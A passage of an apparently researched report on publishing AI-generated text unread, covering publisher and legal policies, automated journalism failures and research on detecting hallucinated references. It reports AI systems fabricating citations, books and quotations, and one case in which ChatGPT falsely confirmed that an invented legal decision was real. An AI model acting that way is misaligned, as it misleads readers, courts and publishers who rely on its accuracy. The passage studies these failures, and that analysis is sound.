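
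Dietterich infers more than the evidence strictly supports. An invented reference shows that nobody looked it up, but some authors write the paper themselves and use a model only to format the bibliography. The better argument for the rule is that a reader can't tell such a paper from one that nobody checked.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language technology, rejects papers with invented references before review (desk rejection). Its statement describes a citation as "a formal assertion of a relationship between works", so an invented one is a false statement by the authors even if the rest of the paper is sound. Rejected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. In *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026) supports the policy and adds that the penalty can extend to other submissions by the same authors.

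EACL 2027 uses software from GPTZero to check every entry in each bibliography, and senior organisers examine the ones it flags. A single unverifiable reference can lead to desk rejection. EMNLP, a related conference, has similar rules, and GPTZero says it may also bar every author of such a paper from submitting in both 2026 and 2027.

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of the medical journals *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, would go further and retract any published paper with a hallucinated reference. They argue that researchers "incur responsibility for the entire content of that paper", according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. A publisher's representative objected that research misconduct requires intent, and that universities decide whether it occurred. The two views are compatible, since a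 journal can retract a paper for carelessness without deciding whether anyone meant to deceive.

A faulty reference also doesn't prove that a model wrote it. In September 2026 Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, over allegedly hallucinated references in a book. Dignum denied that the references were fabricated and blamed "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

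Some newsrooms restrict the use of models even where a person reads the result. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because a writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against its AI policy. The *Sydney Morning Herald* removed an academic's article after the academic admitted using AI to write it. The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat anything from a generative model as "unvetted source material", which means reporters must confirm its claims as they would an unknown tipster's.

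All these rules are hard to enforce. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but warned that policing it at scale may be impossible. An author who deletes the model's stray remarks and runs the bibliography through a checking program can pass without having read the paper. The penalties therefore enforce a check on references rather than the much larger duty they are meant to protect.

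### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not require human review of AI-generated text before publication, but it does require some unreviewed text to be labelled. Under *Article 50*, the European Commission's official text of that part of the Act, an organisation must disclose that a text is AI-generated if it publishes the text to inform the public "on matters of public interest". Paragraph 4 lifts this duty if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

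The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation in force since 27 July, amended paragraph 7 of Article 50, on codes of practice, but did not change paragraph 4. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives a maximum fine of 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Companies with older AI systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but publishers got no extra time to add labels.

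In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defines review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control requires an editor with real authority to change or reject the text. A spell-check, an automated review or a quick approval is not enough. In one of the guidelines' examples, a second AI system edits AI-generated articles and a person checks them only for grammar, so the articles need a label.

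The exemption also lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, so a publisher could lose it by letting a model shorten approved articles for its app. For this reason, Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* advises the law firm's clients to review their contracts with agencies and journalists. Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice that commits them to a policy for human review, though news organisations may rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

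The Commission's examples of text covered by the rule include a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council and a weather service's storm warning. The rule does not cover novels or ordinary product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health, safety or sustainability. A library in an EU country would be a borderline case, because public services are on the Commission's list of topics, but the matter must also merit public debate, which a library's summer hours rarely do.

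The picture could be harder to exempt from labelling than the notice, because human review removes the duty to label text but not Article 50's separate duty to label deepfakes. The Commission defines deepfakes broadly enough to include realistic pictures of people who could plausibly exist, so the library might have to label a picture of two invented children if it looks like a real photograph.

### Drafts that can go out unread

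The Associated Press also set the best-known precedent for publishing drafts without human review. In June 2014 it announced that software would write its reports on company earnings. Staff had been writing about 300 of these each quarter, and the software could produce up to 4,400. AP said journalists could then report on what the figures meant instead of processing them. At first a person read every automated report and logged the errors. In October the reports began to go out with no human involvement. The following January, AP told the technology site The Verge that the system was making fewer errors than its staff had in earlier years. AP gave no error rate, so the comparison is hard to assess.

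That software did not generate text as a language model does. It filled in templates, choosing between phrases such as "beat expectations" and "missed expectations" by comparing two numbers. A template can't mention a late fee unless somebody wrote one into it. Its errors come from the data or the rules, and they can be serious:

- In July 2015 an automated AP report stated that Netflix shares had fallen 71 per cent that year. The company had split each share into seven, and the software had not adjusted for it. Each new share was worth 29 per cent of an old one, so seven were worth about 203 per cent, and investors had roughly doubled their money.
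- In June 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara. The earthquake was real but dated from 1925. Scientists had corrected its location in a database, which sent out a new alert, and the newspaper's program turned the alert into a story.
- In August 2023 the newspaper group Gannett published school sports reports in which the blanks for the teams' mascots were still unfilled. It paused the system.

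The unsupported claim in the Netflix report was an insertion, and the unfilled mascot fields were omissions. The earthquake story's error was neither, because the story followed its source exactly and the source was wrong.

AP's record with template reports gives little support for publishing a language model's drafts unread. AP sends out those reports without human review, but it tells staff to vet everything from a generative model. A publisher that wants to skip human review of a language model's drafts needs a replacement for the template's guarantee, and the usual proposal is a program that checks each draft.

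For the library's notice, such a program could compare every time and number with the timetable, check that the last line contains the telephone number, and reject any draft containing "fee", "charge" or "pence". These checks would have caught the late fee, the wrong closing time and the missing number, but not a sentence announcing that borrowing is free all summer. As the library adds checks to close such gaps, the program comes closer to being a template, and the library has less reason to use a model. Relying on a checking program makes most sense when the facts are few and fixed but the wording should vary, as with thousands of product descriptions written from a database.

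Mathematics is better suited to publishing without human review, because a program can verify a proof line by line, provided it is written in a formal language rather than ordinary prose. In 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on unsolved mathematical problems and withdrew three a day later, according to a headline in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. That is 0.4 per cent, which is a minimum because one day is very little time to find mistakes in 722 papers.

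Search summaries are a different case because a search engine generates them on demand, so nobody could read them first. Google defended its AI Overviews in May 2024 after one recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza, an idea taken from a joke on the forum Reddit. The company said the summaries were about as accurate as the short extracts it already showed above search results. It also reported breaches of its content policy on fewer than one in seven million different queries, a rate that covers forbidden content and doesn't measure accuracy. Both claims come from Google and describe the system as it was in 2024.

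The economic argument for leaving some drafts unread is easier to judge when written out. Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains a harmful fault, *d* the chance that a reader catches it, *L* the loss if it is published, and *c* the cost of reading. Reading pays for itself when:

$$
p \cdot d \cdot L > c
$$

Suppose a worker paid £15 an hour takes two minutes to read a short text, which costs 50 pence. If 2 per cent of a shop's product descriptions have a fault, each fault costs £5 in returned goods, and a reader would catch 80 per cent of them, reading saves an average of 8 pence per description. That is less than the reading costs, so the shop should publish them unread. If the library's notice has the same chance of a wrong closing time, and the error would cost visitors £200 in time and fares, reading saves an average of £3.20 and is clearly worth doing.

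People who want every draft read can reasonably reply that the loss usually falls on someone else. Visitors bear the loss from the wasted trip, and a publisher that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low. Legal penalties and arXiv's bans can correct this by shifting more of the loss to the publisher. The formula also leaves out any duty a publisher owes regardless of cost, which was the subject of Castel's ruling.

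### Reading without checking

If readers catch only 10 per cent of faults (*d*) instead of 80, reading the library's notice saves 40 pence, which is less than it costs. People who regard review as a formality argue that the lower figure is closer to what happens in practice.

According to *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references at ACL's conferences, scientific reviewers often have to assess many papers on unfamiliar topics in a short time, and a late review can get their own submissions rejected. The paper argues that this has shifted the focus from rigorous evaluation to "completing reviews under strict time constraints". Reviewers therefore have little incentive to look up every reference.

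Editors can be fooled too. The *Mississippi Free Press* published an AI-written column under the name of an author who did not exist. Tobitt reports that nothing about the contributor seemed suspicious until an invoice arrived under a different name. A year earlier, the magazine *Wired* had also caught a supposed freelance journalist through an accounting check after its editors missed the deception.

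Authors' assurances are no more reliable. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reports that five of the 17 references in a 2025 paper in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* appear not to exist, and three more have wrong links or identifiers. One of the invented articles was attributed to Retraction Watch's co-founder, Ivan Oransky. The authors had used an AI tool for language editing and stated that they reviewed the content. Retraction Watch reported that one of them had asked ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes. A lawyer in Castel's case had likewise asked ChatGPT whether one of its invented decisions was real, and it answered yes.

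The alternative is to require evidence for each claim instead of a declaration that somebody read the text. In its statement, ACL already asks that "every claim and reference be grounded in verifiable reality". The writer would list each factual claim with its source and the passage that supports it, so that a second person or a program could check any entry. For the library's notice, the writer could list lines from the timetable beside the opening hours but would have nothing to list beside the late fee. Even someone who knew nothing about libraries would see that the fee had no source.

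Tracing each claim in the draft back to its source would not catch the missing telephone number, because it finds only insertions. Finding omissions requires a separate checklist of what the request asked for, which is then compared with the draft. Advocates of tracing mostly have invented references in mind and tend to overlook this.

Tracing also can't correct a bad source. The earthquake story and the advice about glue would both have passed, since each matched a record or a web page. A reference can exist and still not support the sentence that cites it, so finding it in a database isn't enough. Some sentences in any article are judgements or syntheses that no single passage supports. Tracing is still useful despite these limits, because a reader who has the list of sources can spend the time saved on the claims that need judgement.

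### Failures in print

Well-documented cases show which of these safeguards would have helped. *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault is it?"), a Chinese news article by 李 and 梅 (2026), describes a commentary on the ageing brain in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The commentary's two authors asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs, which identify papers in a medical database, into formatted references, and they did not check the result. Most of the dozen or more references could not be found in public databases.

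The task was poorly suited to a language model because each number identifies exactly one paper, which an ordinary lookup program can return without guessing. The error was a substitution, like the red bicycle, so it counts as both an omission and an insertion. The authors had also generated the commentary's figure with AI, which broke the journal's rule against using image generators unless the software is itself the subject of research. But they had asked for the figure, so it was neither an omission nor an insertion.

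The *Chicago Sun-Times* came closer to publishing AI-generated text unread. In May 2025 it printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist, though the list attributed them to real authors. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list and had not checked it. The newspaper received it in a supplement from King Features, an outside company, and did not normally edit such material. Each organisation could assume that someone else had read the list. Looking up the titles in a library catalogue would have revealed the fake books within minutes.

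Consultants and governments have made the same mistake. In *A major KPMG report on AI*, an article about GPTZero's warning that invented citations are on the rise, Hale (2026) described a report by the accounting firm KPMG as full of AI hallucinations. In 2025 Deloitte, another accounting firm, refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained non-existent references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, counted five times that AI-generated text or citations had embarrassed governments. South Africa withdrew an AI policy because of fake sources, according to a headline that Retraction Watch listed.

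| What appeared | The fault | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PNAS* commentary, September 2025 | Invented references in place of real ones | Omission and insertion | Retraction in July 2026 |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list, May 2025 | Ten invented books | Insertion | The newspaper withdrew the section, and King Features dropped the writer |
| Deloitte report, July 2025 | Invented references and quotation | Insertion | A corrected version and a partial refund |
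| South African AI policy | Invented sources | Insertion | Withdrawal |
| KPMG report on AI | AI hallucinations | Insertion, if they were invented citations | Critical press coverage in June 2026 |

A smaller error at *The New York Times* was harder to catch by looking things up. Tobitt reports that the newspaper printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him. A reader who knew Poilievre's politics might have found nothing wrong with it. Only a comparison with a recording or transcript would have revealed that he hadn't said those words.

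Pictures have caused retractions too. Tangermann's *New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper* reports that the journal withdrew a paper because its authors had used AI to manipulate a medical photograph. A picture has no bibliography to check, so tracing it would mean comparing it with the original file.

Almost all of these cases are insertions, but that doesn't show that omissions are rarer. Anyone can search for a book and find that it doesn't exist, but readers can't tell that a report left out a required warning unless they know what its writer asked the model to include. Catalogues of published errors, including Charlotin's, therefore probably miss most omissions.

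### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about duty, which measurement cannot settle. A judge who holds that lawyers must answer for their briefs can do so regardless of how often models make mistakes. But most people also defend their position by its results, and they disagree about three matters of fact, each of which affects a term in the formula for when reading a draft is worthwhile.

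One question is whether a model's uncertainty reliably marks the drafts likely to contain inventions. If it did, a publisher could estimate the risk *p* for each draft and read only those above some threshold. If uncertainty is no higher for inventions than for facts, every draft carries a similar risk and publishing any of them unread is a gamble.

People also disagree about whether errors are becoming rare, which would lower *p* for all drafts. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links, carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past" on 28 November. Six months earlier, Charlotin's count of court cases had been rising steeply. Both could be right, because the total number of errors can rise while the error rate falls if people use the models much more.

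The remaining dispute is over the value of *d*, or how many faults checks catch, whether a person or a program does the checking. It matters most to the argument between those who want every draft read and those who consider reading a formality. Giving readers more time would help if careful readers catch most faults, but if they miss most faults even with more time, requiring someone to read the draft mainly determines who gets blamed.

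## Whether a model carries a signal that it is inventing

There is good evidence that some signals of whether a model is inventing a detail or recalling it exist in its internal activity and in how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question. If these signals were reliable enough, a publisher could read only the riskier drafts, or only the doubtful lines in each. So far they miss too many inventions, and flag too many facts, for a publisher to use them to decide which drafts can go out unread. The signals are weaker still for dropped instructions.

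### Declining as the default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happens inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user asks about a person. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. For each prompt, they mapped how features strengthened or weakened one another, then tested the map by turning features up or down in the original model.

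When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. According to the map, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question is, and an unfamiliar name activates them more strongly. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, instead activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball". Post-training seems to have created the default of not answering. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

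Turning up the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Turning them down in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can misfire. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous one that he didn't write, though it declined to name one by the much less well-known Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several "known answer" features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

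These experiments count against the claim in *Incentives or Ontology?* that a transformer has no internal state corresponding to ignorance. But that state depends heavily on whether a name is familiar, so it can fail to flag an invented detail about a well-known person. An editor might easily overlook the same kind of error in a draft.

The evidence is also limited to a few prompts and one model from 2024. Lindsey and colleagues report that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those prompts. They often had to push features far beyond their normal activity to change an answer. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

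### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to mark invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing. They first had Llama models write long answers to thousands of factual prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not. The probe learned to predict those labels from the list of numbers *h* that the model computes for each token at a late layer:

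$$
p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)
$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and *σ* converts the result to a probability that token *i* belongs to an invented detail. Each detail's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year.

Such a detector is usually measured by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen invented detail higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached 0.87, and a version that also trained some extra weights inside the model reached 0.90. The better version caught 72 per cent of the invented details when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the sound ones.

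Those figures depend on imperfect labels. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84 per cent of 50 details. When the team planted errors in passages, the labelling procedure found 81 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged details.

The probe also may not detect the act of inventing. Probes trained on one model worked nearly as well on text by another, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the original. A probe applied to another model's finished text has no access to what happened when that model wrote it. Much of the signal may therefore be how plausible a detail is according to the model processing the text.

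This helps publishers, who can't see inside a commercial model but could run its draft through an open model fitted with a probe. However, all the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model lacks the facts needed to detect a large model's errors.

A probe can also score highly by learning a pattern in its training examples that has little to do with what the model has learned. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) cites earlier research in which classifiers trained on many examples did better with random representations than with those of a trained model. Such patterns are a less likely explanation for Obeso and colleagues' results, because their probes also worked on medical questions and mathematics problems that they had not been trained on.

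Long reasoning may weaken simple probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that use a model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it starts to answer, to predict whether it will succeed. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, a simple probe, which takes a weighted sum of that activity, had an AUC of 0.64, and a more complex one had 0.76. The activity still contained some information about success that the weighted sum could not extract.

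### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach needs no access to the model's internals. The program asks the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. This measure is called semantic entropy:

$$
H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c
$$

Here *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, so each group has a share of one third and *H* is 1.10. If it had given the same date each time, *H* would be 0.

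Obeso and colleagues compared semantic entropy with their probes. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.81 on short trivia answers by Llama 3.3 70B, which fell to 0.71 on long answers. It also takes much more computation than a probe, because the model has to produce many extra answers. Its main weakness is that a model can repeat the same false answer every time, although consistent answers are often right.

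### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues provide the best case against relying on existing detectors. They would reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask the same model about ten rewordings of it. If the model answers any of them correctly, they classify the error as a semantic illusion. If it answers none correctly but expresses doubt in any answer, they classify the error as expressed uncertainty. If it does neither, they classify the error as a confabulation.

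Suppose four models are asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and each names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. Ten rewordings might then give these results:

| Model | Answers to ten rewordings | Label | Semantic entropy of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Murakami 8, Fosse 2 | Semantic illusion | 0.50 |
| B | Murakami 9, "I don't know" 1 | Expressed uncertainty | 0.33 |
| C | Murakami 7, Annie Ernaux 3 | Confabulation | 0.61 |
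| D | Murakami 10 | Confabulation | 0 |

All four models produced the same false sentence. Agreement would raise some suspicion about A, B and C but none about D. The labels can't be used as a detector, because assigning them requires knowing the right answer.

Labels based on ten rewordings agreed well with labels based on thirty, but some errors probably still end up in the wrong group. In a typical semantic illusion, Llama 3.1 8B answered 13 per cent of the rewordings correctly. If the attempts were independent, it would fail all ten rewordings about 25 per cent of the time, and all thirty about 1.5 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by also varying the instructions and sampling settings, which gives the model more chances to answer correctly.

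### Fourteen methods re-evaluated

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on short factual questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They labelled the errors twice, the second time adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", but gave the methods only the original questions. The table shows the average results for the methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty.

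| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, doubt not invited | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, doubt invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Errors corrected, doubt not invited | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Errors corrected, doubt invited | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error. Confabulations were clearly the hardest to detect only when the labelling included the invitation. Under that labelling, only 4 per cent of the wrongly answered questions still counted as confabulations, and the methods differed greatly, so the 50 per cent figure is rough.

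The difference in correction rates is more convincing. These methods corrected about 30 per cent of semantic illusions and less than 4 per cent of confabulations. Kim and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't simply follow from defining a confabulation as an error that rewording can't fix, because it also appears for methods that don't use rewording. Only methods that supplied outside information corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20 per cent.

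Kim and colleagues don't regard expressed uncertainty as hallucination, so they count it as a failure when a detector flags it. For an editor, it may be a success. The label applies to the whole question, which can receive it because the model expressed doubt about one rewording, even if its original answer sounded certain. This happened with Model B in the Nobel example, so a detector that flags B's first answer has found doubt that the reader couldn't see.

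Among the methods that estimate uncertainty, those that read a model's internal activity were the best at detecting confabulations, and those that used its stated confidence were the worst. When Kim and colleagues asked models to attach a confidence score to each answer, models from several families gave high scores to wrong answers.

### Signals for a dropped instruction

A probe can score the tokens that state an invented fee. When a draft omits a telephone number, there are no such tokens to score, so a detector has to evaluate the whole draft or predict the omission beforehand.

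*Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested several signals on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. The four models tested had up to 13 billion parameters and are now old. Asking them for their confidence gave AUCs of 0.50 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. The probability of the whole response did best, at 0.61. But that probability falls as a response gets longer, and the responses that broke instructions tended to be longer, so it may have detected little more than length.

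Agreement among repeated answers is unsuitable here. "Regular exercise strengthens muscles" and "Regular exercise reduces stress" differ in meaning, but both can satisfy the same instruction. Ten library notices could also have the same meaning and all lack a requested telephone number.

Heo and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, using responses of similar length that GPT-4 had written to follow an instruction, break it plainly or break it subtly. In one example, a CV had to include the words "friends" and "Hanson", and the subtly faulty version had only one of them. Probes reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.79 on the plain failures but only 0.51 to 0.58 on the subtle ones. A notice that is correct except for a missing telephone number resembles the subtle cases. Because GPT-4 wrote the responses, the test measures whether probes of a model's activity can detect faults in text the model did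 not write, which may differ from detecting its own omissions.

Good writing can also make a model's confidence a poor sign of whether a response follows the instruction. Llama 2 7B gave an average confidence of 7.4 out of 9 to well-written responses that broke the instruction, and 7.0 to less well-written ones that followed it.

Predicting compliance in advance works better, but only for familiar kinds of instruction. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, trained a probe to predict compliance from a model's activity before it began to answer. On new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.88. On new kinds of instruction the probe did little better than chance, which suggests that it had not detected a general signal of compliance. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) have since examined whether instruction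 following is a single process. The library could train a probe on requests to end with a telephone number, but a program that checks for the number would be simpler and more accurate.

More recent studies asked models to state their instructions, and the models did poorly. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B took part in 240 conversations in which users added and withdrew rules. By the eighth turn it was following 65 per cent of the rules in force, down from 89 per cent in the first. The researchers then told it to list the current rules before each answer. Its lists were correct 0.3 per cent of the time, and its compliance got worse. Some lists left out rules, and others contained rules that nobody had given.

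*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tested a model trained to avoid certain ingredients. Fine-tuning raised compliance from 4 to 90 per cent, but the model's score for stating its constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A probe predicted which ingredients the model would avoid only 6.4 percentage points better than a guess based on how often it avoided each one. The model's own reports were more accurate than the probe, the reverse of what Heo and colleagues found. A model can evidently follow an instruction without being able to list it, so a faulty list is weak evidence that the draft is faulty.

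### How good a signal would have to be

A detector that makes many errors can still help an editor decide what to check. Suppose an article contains 100 names and dates, five of them invented. A probe that performed as well as Obeso and colleagues' did on long answers would flag three or four of the five, along with nine or ten correct ones. The editor would look up about 13 details instead of 100, but would miss one or two of the invented ones.

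Publishing unflagged drafts unread requires much more. Suppose that a share *p* of notices contain one false detail, and that the detector catches a share *r* of false details and wrongly flags a share *f* of sound ones. If it treats each detail independently, the share of unflagged notices that are faulty is:

$$
q=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}
$$

In the earlier library example, 2 per cent of notices had a wrong closing time, and reading notices was worthwhile only if at least about 0.31 per cent were faulty. With *r* at 72 per cent and *f* at 10 per cent, *q* is 0.63 per cent, which is above that threshold, so the library should still read the unflagged notices.

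False alarms would also remove most of the saving. If a notice has ten details, a detector that wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct details will flag about 65 per cent of faultless notices. To let nine out of ten faultless notices through, it could wrongly flag only about 1 per cent of correct details. It would also have to catch about 85 per cent of false details to bring *q* below 0.31 per cent. The filter for malformed hands, which discarded 19 per cent of good pictures, would not meet that standard either.

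In a test on SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues automatically stopped Llama 3.3 70B and substituted "I don't know" whenever a probe's score for a token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80 per cent of the questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones, and the researchers concluded that the method was not ready for practical use.

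Even these estimates overstate how well the probe would work for the library. Obeso and colleagues trained it to detect claims that are false about the world, not claims that contradict a supplied document, such as a closing time that differs from the timetable. If the library really does charge 20 pence a day for late items, a perfect detector of false claims would not flag the unwanted mention of the fee.

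## Whether the failures shrink as models improve

Detectors would matter less if faults became rare, because a publisher could then accept the few that got through. The evidence that faults are becoming rare is mixed. The best models of late 2026 invent far fewer references than ChatGPT did in 2023, and web search reduces invention further. But weaker models still invent many, progress has not been steady, and longer drafts give even a good model more chances to make errors.

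### Three error rates

Reports of progress often conflict because they measure different things. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and then write a batch of articles:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 10 |
| Questions declined | 2 | 30 |
| **Wrong answers among all questions** | 8% | 10% |
| **Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly** | 80% | 25% |
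| Facts stated in each article | 20 | 5 |
| **Articles with at least one false fact** | 82% | 54% |

With *r* right answers, *w* wrong ones, *a* abstentions and *k* facts in each article, the three rates are:

$$
\frac{w}{r+w+a},\qquad \frac{w}{w+a},\qquad 1-\left(1-\frac{w}{r+w}\right)^{k}
$$

The last formula assumes that errors are independent and as common in articles as among the questions the model chose to answer.

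Model A gives fewer false answers overall, but when it doesn't know something it nearly always guesses. Its articles are also faulty more often than Model B's, because they state four times as many facts. At equal length, they would be faulty less often. If all the facts in the longer articles were required and a missing one counted as a fault, Model A's articles would be faulty 88 per cent of the time and Model B's 92 per cent.

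The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis defines "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. This measures how readily the model guesses rather than declining to answer. In 2025, OpenAI compared two models on SimpleQA without web search and found them about equally accurate. But the older model gave a false answer to 99 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 33 per cent for the newer one. Someone publishing drafts unread needs to know the share of drafts with at least one fault, which is the measure researchers report least often.

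### The source of an optimistic headline

In November, Retraction Watch ran a headline that hallucinated references may be a thing of the past. It probably refers to a Stanford study published on 2 November 2026. The subject and date fit, and TechInsider, a Russian technology site, had covered that study four days earlier under a headline that AI models no longer invent references.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original experiments, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55 per cent of the citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some of the other models still invented them.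 In a blog post about the study, Turner (2026) describes the strongest models as "at or approaching zero".

This is good evidence of improvement, and it fits earlier results. In May 2024, before web search was a routine part of ChatGPT, *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) reported that 39.6 per cent of GPT-3.5's references were invented, compared with 28.6 per cent of GPT-4's and 91.4 per cent of Google Bard's.

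The headline still overstates the study's findings. Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. For fake citations, which started at 55 per cent, that threshold is 11 per cent, and individual models can remain well above the trend. They class two related faults, invented software package names and false statements about niche subjects, as weaker but still present. They also don't say in their summary of the citation experiment whether the models could search the web.

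### Biomedical references from 26 models

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) found much more fabrication. The team removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked models to supply it in full. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and had no web search. The team looked up every title in four indexes and counted a reference as fabricated if none listed such a paper.

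Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent were fabricated. The rate for individual models ranged from 10.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 per cent for the small model Ministral 3B. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3 per cent.

That last figure covers five models that differed widely. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8 per cent of its responses and Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.6 per cent, so neither can have fabricated references in more than about a quarter. If the five models counted equally, the two other than these and Opus 4.8 must have fabricated references in at least 60 per cent of responses on average. Within every company's range, the smallest model tested produced the fewest references to real papers with working identifiers. The rate was 13.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A publisher who switches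 to a smaller, cheaper model could therefore lose more accuracy than a year of progress has added.

Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined to answer 52.1 per cent of the time. When it did answer, 21.3 per cent of its references were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined, fabricated 13.0 per cent. The comparison depends on which rate is used:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
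|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, among all responses | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Fabricated, among responses that named no real paper | 16% | More than 81% |
| Responses that named a real paper | 38% | At least 84% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published shares. Opus 4.8 is much less likely to bluff, but its users would have to find more than half of the references elsewhere. Topaz and colleagues treat comparisons between models as descriptive because the models did not all receive the same number of prompts.

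Topaz and colleagues' results probably differ from Queen and Zou's mainly because the tasks were different. A model writing a literature review can choose works it remembers well. Topaz and colleagues' model had to find a paper for one particular sentence. In some cases no suitable paper may exist, since 50 of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference when they were published. Queen and Zou also tested newer models. Their result suggests that a current model can write a short review with few or no fake references, while Topaz and colleagues' result shows what can happen when an author asks for a reference to support a sentence already written.

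Naming a real paper didn't mean that the reference was right:

| | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among those | Every detail right, among all responses |
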